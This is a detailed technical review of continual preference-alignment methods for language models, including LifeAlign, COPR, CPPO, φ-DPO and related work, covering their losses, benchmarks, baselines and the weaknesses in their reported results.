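Let $r$ be the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and the rejected response in a pair. The DPO loss is then $-\log\sigma(r)$, and LifeAlign multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as $r$ grows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FPO}} = -\big(1-\sigma(r)\big)^2\,\log\sigma(r).$$

Li and colleagues call this focalized preference optimization. The factor is close to 1, and the loss nearly identical to DPO's, only for pairs that the policy ranks very badly, although they say this holds for all pairs the policy has not yet learned, those with $r \le 0$.

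| $r$ | $\sigma(r)$ | Factor | Gradient relative to DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.014 | 0.04 |

Training on a new pair starts at $r = 0$ if the policy starts out equal to the reference policy, and there the factor is only 0.25. The gradient falls less than the factor does. Raising $r$ lowers the loss in two ways, through the logarithm and through the factor, so the gradient has two terms. Writing $\sigma$ for $\sigma(r)$, its size relative to DPO's is

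$$(1-\sigma)^2 - 2\sigma(1-\sigma)\log\sigma.$$

A new preference pair therefore starts with about 60% of the influence on training it would have under DPO, and a badly misranked pair has about 20% more than it would under DPO.

Plain DPO already gives learned pairs less weight, although Li and colleagues describe it as treating every pair with equal force. Its gradient at $r = 2$ is about a seventh of its size at $r = -2$. With LifeAlign's loss, the ratio is about 1 to 220. Unlike COPR's loss, LifeAlign's has no target at which training stops, but its gradient on a learned pair soon becomes negligible.

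Whether this protects old pairs depends on the reference policy. If the reference moves with each task, as it usually does in sequential DPO, a replayed pair starts again at $r = 0$, however well the policy had learned it, and would get the same factor as a new pair. Li and colleagues assume that well-learned old pairs start above zero, which requires a reference from before the policy learned them. They call the reference the "unadapted" model, which could mean either the original model or the one from before the current task.

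### Replay, then an edited update

LifeAlign stores examples from earlier tasks, up to a fixed number. When a new task arrives, it trains on that task's data and the stored examples, shuffled together. It then adds a random 20% of the new task's examples to the store and removes the oldest ones if the store is full, so examples from the earliest tasks are lost first. The experience replay baseline in the same experiments had a store of 3,000 examples. If each task added 1,000, a store of that size would hold only the three most recent tasks.

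The third part, which Li and colleagues call short-to-long memory consolidation, takes place after training. The policy trains through LoRA adapters, so each task produces a change in the thin matrices $A$ and $B$. LifeAlign processes the change in each matrix as follows:

1. Singular value decomposition writes the change as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. LifeAlign keeps the strongest patterns until they account for at least 90% of the sum of squared strengths. With strengths of 3, 1 and 0.5, the first pattern accounts for 88%, so it keeps two and drops the third.
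2. It flattens the result into one long vector $u$ and splits it into two parts. The first, $u^{\parallel}$, lies in the space spanned by the stored updates from earlier tasks. The second, $u^{\perp}$, is perpendicular to all of them.
3. It shrinks the overlapping part by a factor $\lambda$, set to 0.5, to give the final update $u^{\perp} + \lambda u^{\parallel}$.
4. It adds this update to the weights and stores a copy for use with later tasks.

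The first step assumes that weak patterns are mostly noise from training, and the third assumes that overlap with earlier updates is harmful. Both steps work on $A$ and $B$ separately, although the model's behavior depends only on their product. Doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ would change both vectors without changing the model. Overlap between these vectors therefore measures overlap in what the model has learned only indirectly.

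### Does overlap mean conflict?

Li and colleagues describe $u^{\parallel}$ as the part of the update that conflicts with earlier preferences, but this part can also agree with them. Suppose a model had only two weights and the first task changed them by (1, 0). If the second task's update is (−0.6, 0.8), it undoes more than half of the first change, and LifeAlign reduces the damage by changing the update to (−0.3, 0.8). If the update is (0.6, 0.8), it moves the first weight further in the direction the first task favored. LifeAlign changes this update to (0.3, 0.8), which discards half of the movement the two tasks agree on. Such agreement is likely in LifeAlign's benchmark, because two of its six tasks reward harmless answers.

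A rule could use the sign of the overlap to shrink only the parts that point against directions that helped earlier. This would still be a guess, because moving further in a direction that once helped can overshoot.

The perpendicular part isn't necessarily safe either. Earlier updates show where training moved the weights, but the model's old answers may also depend on weights that those updates left alone. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) takes a more direct approach in reinforcement learning for safety. It projects each gradient so that its product with $K$, a matrix of inputs representing general capabilities, is zero. A step along this gradient leaves the layer's output for those inputs unchanged, whatever earlier training did. However, the method protects general abilities rather than earlier preferences. *Preference Data Selection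 for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) also protects general abilities, and defines forgetting as a drop on benchmarks unrelated to the preference data.

The sensitivity tests in *LifeAlign* offer some evidence about overlap. Performance was best at $\lambda = 0.5$ and worse towards both 0 and 1. Li and colleagues explain that low values preserve too little old knowledge and high values hold back new learning. Their formula implies the reverse, since $\lambda = 0$ removes all the overlap and $\lambda = 1$ leaves the update unchanged. If overlap were pure conflict, removing all of it should have given the best retention. It did not give the best overall performance, which suggests that some of the overlap was useful, though perhaps only to the new task.

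The overlap may also have been very small. With six tasks, the earlier updates span at most five directions. In an adapter of the size described earlier, each vector has about 131,000 entries, so a random update would have only 0.004% of its squared length in those five directions. Bhandari and colleagues measured nearly perpendicular updates in sequential DPO, though probably for reasons unrelated to what the model had learned. If LifeAlign's updates were also nearly perpendicular, shrinking the overlap would change almost nothing. Li and colleagues do not report the size of the overlap.

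Preferences can also conflict when people want different things from the same prompt. *Beyond Static Models* considers this the main problem when preferences change over time and suggests that LifeAlign is a step towards retrieving old preferences where they apply. But LifeAlign retrieves nothing when it answers. It merges all tasks into one set of weights, so it would blend two incompatible preferences.

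### Six tasks in a row

Li and colleagues tested LifeAlign on six datasets in this order: Capybara-Preferences (general instructions), HC3 (questions with human and ChatGPT answers), Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Safe-RLHF, and TruthfulQA (questions that people often answer wrongly). The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters.

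A language model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, compared each response with a reference answer and graded it from 1 to 10, following instructions written for that task. These grades were the main measure, and the table gives them as percentages. "Final score" is the mean over all six tasks at the end of training.

| Method | How it protects old tasks | Final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | No protection | 44.5 | −9.2 |
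| L2P | Learns short prompts and selects among them | 34.0 | +3.3 |
| GEM | Corrects gradients using stored examples | 45.1 | −10.5 |
| CPPO | Weights for learning and retention | 46.1 | −10.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalty on changing important parameters | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| O-LoRA | Pushes new adapters to be perpendicular to old ones | 48.7 | −18.3 |
| Experience replay | Stored examples | 49.1 | −6.7 |
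| LifeAlign | Replay, new loss, edited updates | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Separate model for each task | | 54.8 | |
| All tasks together | | 57.0 | |

Li and colleagues report a final score of 39.7 for sequential training, but the six task scores they list average 44.5. A similar correction lowers the joint model's score for word overlap with the reference answers from 30.6 to 29.0, just below LifeAlign's 29.1. LifeAlign therefore matched joint training on all their measures, though they present joint training as an upper bound.

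The baselines did not include COPR or iterated RLHF. The joint model had all the data at once, as in iterated RLHF, but was trained by imitation and DPO instead of with a reward model. The baselines did include CPPO, which originally uses PPO and a reward model, but the paper describes every baseline as training by imitation followed by DPO. The reimplementation may therefore have used only CPPO's weighting scheme. If so, its low score would be weak evidence about how well carrying a reward model forward works.

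Experience replay is the fairest comparison because it also stores old examples. For the first five tasks, the average score just after learning each task, calculated from the final scores and backward transfer, was 52.9 for LifeAlign and 52.6 for replay. By the end, LifeAlign's average had risen to 54.2 and replay's had fallen to 45.9. Almost all of LifeAlign's lead on these tasks thus comes from retention, unlike CPPO's lead in its own summarization experiment. LifeAlign also led by 73.4 to 64.9 on the last task, which had no later training to cause forgetting.

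O-LoRA relies most directly on the idea that perpendicular updates are safe, and it showed the most forgetting. Its results are odd, though, because they imply that its scores on the first five tasks, each measured just after learning that task, averaged 64.6, while models trained separately on those tasks averaged only 51.9.

Models with similar average scores can also perform differently on individual tasks. LifeAlign scored 46.5 on helpfulness, compared with 54.0 for the joint model, but it scored higher on both harmlessness tasks and on TruthfulQA.

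### How far the result carries

LifeAlign's advantage over replay depends heavily on the model. It was 3.5 points with Llama-3.1-8B (60.8 against 57.3) but only 0.7 with Mistral-7B (60.1 against 59.4). With plain replay, both models forgot less than Qwen did, so LifeAlign had less forgetting to prevent. Mistral also forgot a little with LifeAlign, with a backward transfer of −1.7. Changing the order of the tasks made less difference. With the order reversed on Qwen, LifeAlign's backward transfer was +0.5, compared with −3.4 for replay.

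Each task in the experiments began with three passes of imitation training, at a learning rate 20 times higher than in the DPO stage that followed, so the results do not show the effect of DPO alone. Thede and colleagues found that imitation training damages a model's other abilities much more than DPO does, so much of the forgetting here may come from the imitation stage.

An ablation on Qwen shows which parts of LifeAlign matter most.

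| New loss | Edited updates | Final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 49.1 | −7.0 |
| Yes | No | 51.8 | −4.5 |
| No | Yes | 55.6 | 0.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 57.4 | +1.3 |

Editing the updates alone added 6.5 points, and the new loss alone added 2.7. The first row nearly matches the result for experience replay, so all four versions probably included stored examples. If so, nobody has yet shown that the edited updates work without old data. Li and colleagues list a version without replay as future work.

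It is also unclear why the edits help. Both steps make the update smaller, and a smaller update should disturb old preferences less, whichever directions it keeps. The paper does not include the simple control of shrinking the whole update by the same amount. The researchers also appear to have tuned the two settings on the benchmark itself, and they do not report repeated runs or human ratings.

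### Combining separate adapters

An earlier method, *Online DPO* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2024), avoids training one task on top of another by training a separate adapter for each subject area from the same starting model. It keeps a few examples from each area and uses them to choose the coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ in a combined adapter, $c_1\Delta_1 + c_2\Delta_2$.

Each adapter is produced by training a fast learner and a slow learner against each other. Both minimize the DPO loss. The fast learner has an extra term that rewards it for separating the two responses in a pair more widely than the slow learner does, while the slow learner's objective improves as it closes that gap. If the slow learner reaches the lower DPO loss, the two swap roles. This is meant to keep the training signal from fading as the policy learns the pairs, which is the opposite of what LifeAlign's loss does.

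Qi and colleagues support the contest with a theorem about regret, the gap between the method's loss and the best achievable loss. The theorem lowers only the minimum possible regret and sets no limit on how large regret can be, so it doesn't guarantee better performance.

The combined adapter was tested on CPPO's two summarization tasks, with a preference metric whose scale differs from CPPO's. With the smallest GPT-2 model, plain sequential DPO scored 5.75 on the relationship posts after the first task and 5.77 after the second, so there was no forgetting to prevent. The combined adapter still scored higher, at 6.40. On the other forums it scored 5.64, compared with 4.79 for sequential DPO and 4.63 for CPPO. The gain must come from something other than retention. The two adapters may have learned much the same thing about good summaries, and adding them together could strengthen it. Storing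 more than 500 examples in total gave no improvement.

### Putting the old preference into the new loss

Lou and colleagues change the DPO loss so that it includes the earlier preference directly. Let $r_2$ be the difference in implicit reward that the policy has learned for a pair in the current stage, and $r_1$ the difference that the previous stage's model had learned for the same pair. The second-stage loss is

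$$-\log\sigma(r_2 - \alpha r_1).$$

The value of $r_1$ is fixed, and $\alpha$ sets how much the old preference counts. Pairs on which the old and new criteria agree count for more than pairs on which they differ. Suppose the previous model favors one response by $r_1 = 2$ and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If people also prefer this response on the new criterion, the pair's initial gradient weight is 0.73, compared with 0.50 in plain DPO. If they prefer the other response, the initial weight is 0.27.

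The first stage's implicit reward in effect serves as a frozen reward model. The method needs no old examples, but it does need the probabilities that every earlier model assigns to the responses in each new pair. When all the criteria apply to the same responses, as in the experiments, the developer can save these probabilities from earlier rounds. With new prompts, the developer has to keep the earlier models and run them again. The method also protects earlier preferences only on the new prompts.

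Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, using data altered to include refusals as harmless answers. GPT-4 compared the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the new loss to one trained with plain sequential DPO, and preferred the former's helpful answers about 80% of the time but its harmless answers only about 41% of the time. In a separate test of 200 safe questions, the model trained with plain sequential DPO refused 30% to 63%, depending on the length of training, and the model trained with the new loss refused none.

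These effects are large for such a small change in the objective. If both stages reached their ideal policies, the first reward would count $1 + \alpha$ times instead of once, and $\alpha$ was only 0.1. Plain sequential DPO must therefore have ended up far from its ideal compromise between the two rewards.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can forget earlier preferences even when later ones don't conflict with them. They trained a model on four artificial preferences in turn, each for responses containing a particular marker. A response can contain all four markers, and the later stages neither reward nor penalize the earlier markers.

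| Marker | In responses after plain sequential DPO | In responses with the old preferences in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.7% | 98.0% |
| Second | 1.3% | 77.7% |
| Third | 0% | 64.7% |
| Fourth | 99.7% | 83.3% |

Models trained with plain sequential DPO kept only the last preference, whereas those trained with the new loss produced all four markers in half of their responses. The forgetting under plain DPO was much clearer than Bhandari and colleagues found with real objectives, some of which compete. The difference between the two methods was also smaller with four real criteria from HelpSteer2. Models trained with the new loss won 55% to 58% of comparisons on the first three criteria and 49% on the last.

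### The same factor with cleaner labels

*φ-DPO*, the image-and-text method mentioned earlier, uses the same factor as LifeAlign and adds an imitation term. The factor comes from focal loss, a computer vision method, and φ-DPO uses it mainly to keep common topics from dominating training. The preferred response in each pair is the dataset's reference answer. A language model is told to write a plausible but subtly flawed rejected response, which people then check. The pairs therefore record whether an answer is correct rather than which answer people prefer. The rejected responses are invented wrong answers to questions from the current task, although the paper describes them as "forgotten" outputs.

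After training on five subject areas in sequence, from satellite images to finance, mean final accuracy was 71.7% with plain DPO and 74.0% with the factor. The factor also improved backward transfer from −1.3 to −0.4 points. About two thirds of the accuracy gain came from learning each new area better and one third from forgetting less. Raising the exponent from 2 to 5 removed most of the benefit.

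The paper's theoretical argument that DPO prevents forgetting is less convincing, because it relies on reading a small DPO loss as a sign that the new model has stayed close to the old one. The loss is about 0.69 when the two models are identical, and it falls only as they move apart on the training pairs. The paper's own lower bound on the divergence between them rises as the loss falls below 0.69.

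There is also evidence against concentrating on misranked pairs. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared two weighting factors with plain DPO on a single task. The factor $1-\sigma(r)$, a milder form of LifeAlign's, favors misranked pairs and gave worse results than DPO. A factor favoring correctly ranked pairs gave better results, raising the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 48.2% to 54.7% on a standard chat benchmark. The paper built on an earlier finding that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, so extra effort on them may be wasted.

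The quality of the labels may explain the difference. In *φ-DPO*, people checked that the rejected answers were wrong, so a pair the model misranks is a real mistake and worth correcting. Liu and colleagues used pairs labeled by GPT-4 or a reward model, where a misranked pair may be a near tie or a labeling error. LifeAlign's benchmark includes Anthropic's comparisons, which were made by individual crowdworkers. LifeAlign's loss may therefore put some of its extra weight on pairs that other people would have ranked differently.

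## How close do these methods come to iterated RLHF?

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of COPR, the method came very close to iterated RLHF. Across three kinds of task, COPR averaged 0.778 out of 1 and iterated RLHF averaged 0.786. Across three groups of subjects, COPR averaged 0.877 and iterated RLHF 0.879. DPO with replay scored about 0.02 lower than COPR in both cases. But iterated RLHF's scores varied so much between runs that the experiments don't show whether it is really ahead, or by how much.

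### The two benchmarks

The main benchmark, TIL-HF (task-incremental learning for human feedback), is the sequence of questions, summaries and film reviews. The policy was Llama-7B, an open model from 2023.

| Stage | Source of the data | Training examples | Preference metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | One-turn conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35,200 | SteamSHP, 2.7 billion parameters |
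| Summaries | Reddit TL;DR | 14,800 | A reward model based on GPT-J, 6.7 billion |
| Reviews | IMDB | 24,900 | DistilBERT sentiment classifier, 70 million |

Each stage has 200 prompts for validation and 1,000 for testing. COPR and the replay baselines kept 5% of the old data, so when training reached the reviews they had about 2,500 old examples, compared with all 50,000 for iterated RLHF.

The second benchmark, DIL-HF (domain-incremental learning for human feedback), is the sequence of 18 Reddit forums mentioned earlier, split into three stages of six. The data come from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. SteamSHP scores the answers at every stage, as it does for the questions in TIL-HF. Because SteamSHP comes from the same research as the forum data, it may score forum answers more accurately than harmlessness, which HH-RLHF is partly meant to teach.

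### When the kind of task changes

The table gives the final TIL-HF scores. "Imitation" means training on the best responses only.

| Method | Questions | Summaries | Reviews | Mean | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation in order | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.580 | 0.708 | −0.043 |
| Imitation with a plain parameter penalty | 0.780 | 0.764 | 0.640 | 0.728 | −0.024 |
| Imitation with elastic weight consolidation | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.645 | 0.736 | −0.013 |
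| Imitation with DER++ | 0.817 | 0.774 | 0.637 | 0.743 | −0.018 |
| Imitation, all tasks together | 0.825 | 0.781 | 0.641 | 0.749 | |
| CoH with replay | 0.807 | 0.743 | 0.625 | 0.725 | −0.027 |
| RRHF with replay | 0.808 | 0.727 | 0.641 | 0.725 | −0.011 |
| IPO with replay | 0.814 | 0.741 | 0.654 | 0.736 | −0.028 |
| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.742 | −0.031 |
| SPIN with replay | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.642 | 0.755 | −0.033 |
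| DPO with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| Iterated RLHF | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 | |

DER++ replays old examples with the model's original outputs for them. CoH trains the model to imitate both good and bad responses, with each labeled as good or bad in the prompt. SPIN runs DPO with human answers as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever wider one.

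The means are calculated from the task scores because Zhang and colleagues give no average for the two methods that train on all tasks together. They report an average of 0.720 for imitation in order, but its three task scores average 0.708.

Iterated RLHF scored 0.078 higher than imitation training on the tasks in order. COPR achieved about 90% of that gain, DPO with replay 65% and CPPO 44%.

COPR scored below iterated RLHF by 0.001 on questions, 0.010 on summaries and 0.012 on reviews. The reported spreads for iterated RLHF were 0.055, 0.043 and 0.074, which are three to six times COPR's. If these spreads are standard deviations over three runs and the tasks vary independently, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in average score across the tasks would run from COPR being about 0.09 behind to about 0.08 ahead. The whole gain of iterated RLHF over imitation training on the tasks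 in sequence would fall within that interval. The assumption of three runs comes from the robustness tests in the February 2024 preprint by Zhang and colleagues.

So Zhang and colleagues are right to call the two results "comparable" only in the sense that the experiment could not distinguish between them. COPR's narrower spread does suggest a practical advantage, since a developer who can train only once can better predict the result.

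COPR's lead over DPO with replay is better supported, because at 0.020 it is more than twice the larger of the two methods' spreads. Only about a sixth of the lead comes from forgetting less. COPR's backward transfer was better by 0.005, and since just two of the three tasks can be forgotten, this adds about 0.003 to the mean. The rest comes from learning each task better in the first place. CPPO's lead over PPO in its summarization experiment had a similar source.

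The backward transfer of −0.019 in the table also seems to understate COPR's loss on the questions, because it averages that loss with a small gain on the summaries during the last stage. COPR's average incremental accuracy was 0.847. If Zhang and colleagues computed this and the other measures as they define them, COPR must have scored at least 0.92 on the questions after the first stage. It ended at 0.866, a drop of at least 0.05.

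### When the subject changes

On the forums, CPPO did best.

| Method | Forums 1–6 | Forums 7–12 | Forums 13–18 | Mean | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation in order | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.853 | 0.832 | −0.022 |
| Imitation, all forums together | 0.831 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.845 | −0.006 |
| DPO with replay | 0.841 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.858 | −0.021 |
| COPR | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.877 | −0.001 |
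| Iterated RLHF | 0.869 | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.879 | −0.0004 |
| CPPO | 0.872 | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.890 | −0.013 |

The methods performed more similarly here than on TIL-HF, and sequential imitation forgot only half as much as it did there. COPR forgot almost nothing. It again led DPO with replay by about 0.02, but here roughly two thirds of that lead came from better retention. The lead is less certain than on TIL-HF because the spread in DPO's average was 0.022, about as large as the lead itself.

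Zhang and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as an upper bound on what continual methods can achieve. CPPO averaged higher than iterated RLHF on the forums, which contradicts this, although the lead is small compared with the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the instability of PPO, as they do in the summarization experiment.

Iterated RLHF has all the old data and also learns by a different method from COPR, so comparing the two cannot separate these effects. A proper upper bound for COPR would be COPR itself trained on all three tasks together. The tables don't include that run, and its score could be above or below 0.786. They do include joint training for imitation, which scored 0.749 on TIL-HF. DER++, trained on the tasks in order, scored 0.743, so a small store of old examples recovered most of what imitation had lost.

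### Why CPPO does better on forums than on tasks

CPPO beat iterated RLHF on the forums but scored 0.044 lower on TIL-HF. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which CPPO carries from stage to stage and protects with Memory Aware Synapses. They say this protection works less well when the kind of task changes, and that the reward model is then a significant bottleneck.

This makes sense given what the reward model has to learn. On the forums, it scores answers to questions throughout, so the parameters that mattered for the first six forums are still useful for the next six. On TIL-HF, it has to score answers, then summaries, then the sentiment of a review. Keeping its parameters close to their old values helps preserve what it learned on earlier tasks but leaves less freedom to learn a new one. CPPO's low score on reviews, 0.649, fits this explanation, because reviews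 were the last task and forgetting can't have caused the low score.

Two other features of CPPO could also produce this pattern. Its retention penalty uses only the new task's prompts, which are a poorer substitute for the old ones when the tasks differ in kind. CPPO's original design also uses no old data, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention adding replay. If they didn't, CPPO lacked the 2,500 old examples that COPR had, which would matter more when the tasks differ more. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on all three tasks after each stage would show how much of the problem comes from the reward model.

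### Claims that the scores do not support

On TIL-HF, COPR, DPO and SPIN all did better than every form of imitation, including joint training. Zhang and colleagues write that all the preference-based methods outperform the imitation methods, but CoH and RRHF, at 0.725, score below all three imitation methods that have some protection against forgetting. IPO ties with elastic weight consolidation, and CPPO is just behind DER++.

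They also explain that learning from real rejected responses helps methods such as COPR beat SPIN, which generates its own. But only COPR and DPO beat SPIN, while RRHF and IPO scored lower than SPIN even though they had the same real rankings.

COPR also doesn't forget the least on TIL-HF, where RRHF, elastic weight consolidation and DER++ all had slightly better backward transfer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge RRHF's result and suggest that RRHF doesn't overfit the replayed pairs because its loss falls to zero as soon as the policy assigns the preferred response a higher probability than the other. But the same loss should have limited forgetting on the forums too, and RRHF's backward transfer there was −0.037, the worst of any method tested. The differences are so small that chance may explain much of the methods' order.

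The version of COPR in the February 2024 preprint forgot more than the published version. Its backward transfer was −0.029, compared with −0.024 for DPO with replay, and its average accuracy was 0.774. The published version, which used a different reward and loss, retained more but had almost the same overall score.

### Which parts of COPR matter

Zhang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of COPR one at a time on TIL-HF.

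| Version | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Full COPR | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| No imitation term | 0.772 | −0.017 |
| Constraints with fixed multipliers | 0.759 | −0.028 |
| Plain replay instead of constraints | 0.752 | −0.025 |
| No fitting to the new targets | 0.733 | −0.044 |
| No constraints | 0.712 | −0.056 |

Removing the constraints caused the largest loss, 0.066, but it also removed all the old data. Plain replay recovered 0.040 of that loss, so the stored examples account for most of the benefit. The stored targets and adjustable multipliers account for the remaining 0.026.

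With plain replay, COPR scored 0.752, no better than the 0.758 of DPO with replay, and its backward transfer was nearly the same. This weakens the argument that COPR's fixed targets prevent the overfitting that DPO suffers on replayed pairs. Zhang and colleagues specify in the preprint that the replay version applies the same fitting loss to the stored examples, so it should have had that protection. IPO, which also stops at a fixed gap, did worse than DPO. However, the published paper's appendix describes IPO in words that the preprint used for a different method, so it isn't entirely clear which method they ran.

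Fixing COPR's adjustable multipliers at 1 lowered its score to 0.759, almost exactly DPO's, so its advantage over DPO seems to depend on adjusting them. But the multipliers may hardly have changed during such short training. Publishing their values throughout a run would show how much they changed.

Removing the imitation term lowered the score by only 0.006 and slightly reduced forgetting. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reduction in forgetting to the model learning each task less well and so having less to forget.

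The version with no constraints had an average incremental accuracy of only 0.720, which is hard to explain. Constraints come from old tasks, and there are none during the first task, so this version should do as well as full COPR at that stage. If it scored 0.87 there, its average after the second stage would have to be 0.58 to produce the reported figure, and it would then have to rise to 0.712 after a third stage without constraints. Either the run differed from full COPR in some other way or the number is wrong. The effect of removing the constraints is probably real, but its size is doubtful.

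### Preference collapse

COPR is also meant to prevent preference collapse, in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. If 70% of people want a detailed answer and 30% want a short one, a collapsed model gives the detailed answer nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues take the term from a 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues tested for this by measuring how varied the responses were. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, and MSTTR is the average share of distinct words in segments of equal length. Entropy rises as the text uses a wider range of words more evenly. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap, so a lower value means more variety.

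| Responses | Distinct-2 | MSTTR | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.686 | 0.693 | 6.530 | 0.102 |
| COPR | 0.661 | 0.704 | 6.322 | 0.097 |
| RRHF with replay | 0.497 | 0.599 | 5.146 | 0.142 |
| DPO with replay | 0.419 | 0.541 | 4.276 | 0.192 |

COPR's responses were about as varied as human ones, and DPO's were much more repetitive. The differences are large and consistent across all four measures. But the comparison doesn't include DPO after a single task, so it is unclear whether continual training caused the repetition or DPO with these settings would have produced it anyway. The comparison also leaves out iterated RLHF. Reinforcement learning is known to make responses less varied, so COPR's responses might be more varied than those of iterated RLHF, which would be a more interesting result than a tie on the preference metrics.

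Responses can also vary in wording without reflecting minority preferences. For example, a model could word every answer differently but make them all detailed, even though some people prefer short ones. A direct test would use prompts on which people are known to disagree and compare the split in the model's responses with the split in people's preferences. COPR's targets leave some probability on the rejected response, but the amount does not depend on how many people preferred it.

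The other evidence for collapse is the widening gap in probability between preferred and rejected responses in DPO's stored pairs. Zhang and colleagues plotted the average gap after each task, on a scale up to 0.2. These values are too large for probabilities of whole responses, so they are probably averages per token or shares within a pair.

The widening gap would be a sign of overfitting if it occurred only on the stored pairs, but the plot does not cover other pairs from the same tasks. The gap may have affected the variety of DPO's responses, but it had little effect on measured retention, since DPO's backward transfer on TIL-HF was only 0.005 worse than COPR's.

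### What GPT-4 and people thought

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate responses from COPR, DPO and RRHF for relevance, helpfulness, correctness, coherence and safety, on a scale from 1 to 5. They presented each pair of responses in both orders, because language models can favor whichever comes first. COPR got the best ratings overall, and DPO was particularly weak on coherence, a criterion that covered repetition and odd characters. These ratings agree with the diversity results.

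People gave similar ratings, but their ratings are not an independent check. Zhang and colleagues say the human evaluation was "modified based on the results of the GPT-4 assessment", which suggests that the raters started from GPT-4's scores and corrected them. Raters who see a score before giving their own tend to stay near it.

GPT-4 was also sometimes lenient. In the example that illustrates the rating prompt, it gave full marks for correctness to the claim that Nero was evil because he killed his mother with a sword, although ancient historians report that he sent others to kill her. It gave 5 out of 5 to a COPR summary that repeated the post's title almost word for word and added that the writer wanted advice.

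The ratings may not describe the published version of COPR. The reward and the loss changed between the preprint and the published paper, but the example responses are identical, including several long ones. Two differently trained models would be very unlikely to write the same paragraphs, so at least the examples, and perhaps all the rated responses, almost certainly come from the earlier model.

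None of the ratings include iterated RLHF, so the claim that COPR comes close to it rests entirely on the preference metrics. These metrics can differ from human ratings, as they did for CPPO's summaries.

### Other base models, task orders and settings

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues tested the earlier version of COPR by changing one condition at a time, with three random seeds for each condition.

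| Condition | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, 5% replay, questions then summaries then reviews | 0.774 | −0.029 |
| Questions, reviews, summaries | 0.781 | −0.027 |
| Summaries, questions, reviews | 0.762 | −0.049 |
| Reviews, summaries, questions | 0.784 | −0.006 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.751 | −0.006 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.772 | −0.014 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.796 | −0.029 |
| 1% replay | 0.764 | −0.041 |
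| 2% replay | 0.778 | −0.022 |
| 10% replay | 0.784 | −0.019 |

COPR worked under all of them. It kept most of its performance with 1% of the old data, or 352 of the 35,200 questions, though it forgot more. It forgot 0.007 less with 2% than with 5%, which is probably noise, since more old data should not increase forgetting. That difference is larger than COPR's advantage over DPO in backward transfer on the main benchmark.

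Changing the order of the tasks changed COPR's average accuracy by up to 0.022, about as much as its published lead over DPO. Moving from Llama to Llama 2 also added 0.022, which put COPR above the 0.786 that iterated RLHF reached with the older model. These tests show that COPR's score is fairly stable, but they don't show that its lead is, because they include no baselines. DPO or iterated RLHF might have gained just as much from a better base model or a more favorable task order.

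Llama 2, also from 2023, is the newest model in these tests, and models of its generation are a weak guide to current ones. Developers today usually start from a chat model with extensive preference training, so the first new task could damage preferences the model already had. TIL-HF would not detect this, because it measures only what the model learned during its three stages. Three stages are also too few to show whether small losses add up.

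The researchers who designed COPR produced all the scores, including those of the baselines, and the result for DPO may depend on how carefully they tuned it. They report a search over $\beta$ for COPR but not for DPO. In the preprint, COPR's average accuracy was 0.774 at $\beta = 0.5$, but 0.694 at $\beta = 5$ and 0.761 at $\beta = 0.1$, close to DPO's 0.758. If DPO is equally sensitive to this setting, a similar search could have raised its score enough to close much of the gap.

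## What does leaving out the reward model save, and what does it give up?

Leaving out the reward model saves computation and memory but not human labeling, because people still have to rank responses for every new task. Some of the saving credited to methods such as COPR comes from not retraining on all the old data, which CPPO also avoids even though it has a reward model. Without a reward model, developers lose a ready way to score responses that nobody has ranked, including the policy's own.

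### What each arrangement costs

| Cost | New reward model for each task | Iterated RLHF | CPPO | DPO or COPR with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New human rankings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward-model training | New rankings | Old and new rankings | New rankings | None |
| Generating and scoring responses | New prompts | Old and new prompts | New prompts | None |
| Models used in policy training | Four | Four | Four | Two |
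| Kept from earlier tasks | Old reward models, if still useful | All rankings | The reward model and a weight for each of its parameters | A sample of rankings |

The model counts for PPO, DPO and COPR come from a later revision of *COPF* by Zhang and colleagues. PPO's four models are the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic, an auxiliary network that predicts rewards.

The critic takes up much more memory than the reward model because it is trained, while the reward model is frozen. In a common setup, a network in training uses about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimizer statistics, and a frozen one uses 2. If every network had 7 billion parameters, PPO would need about 252 GB for its two networks in training and two frozen ones, and DPO would need about 126 GB for one of each. The critic accounts for 112 GB of the difference and the reward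 model for 14 GB.

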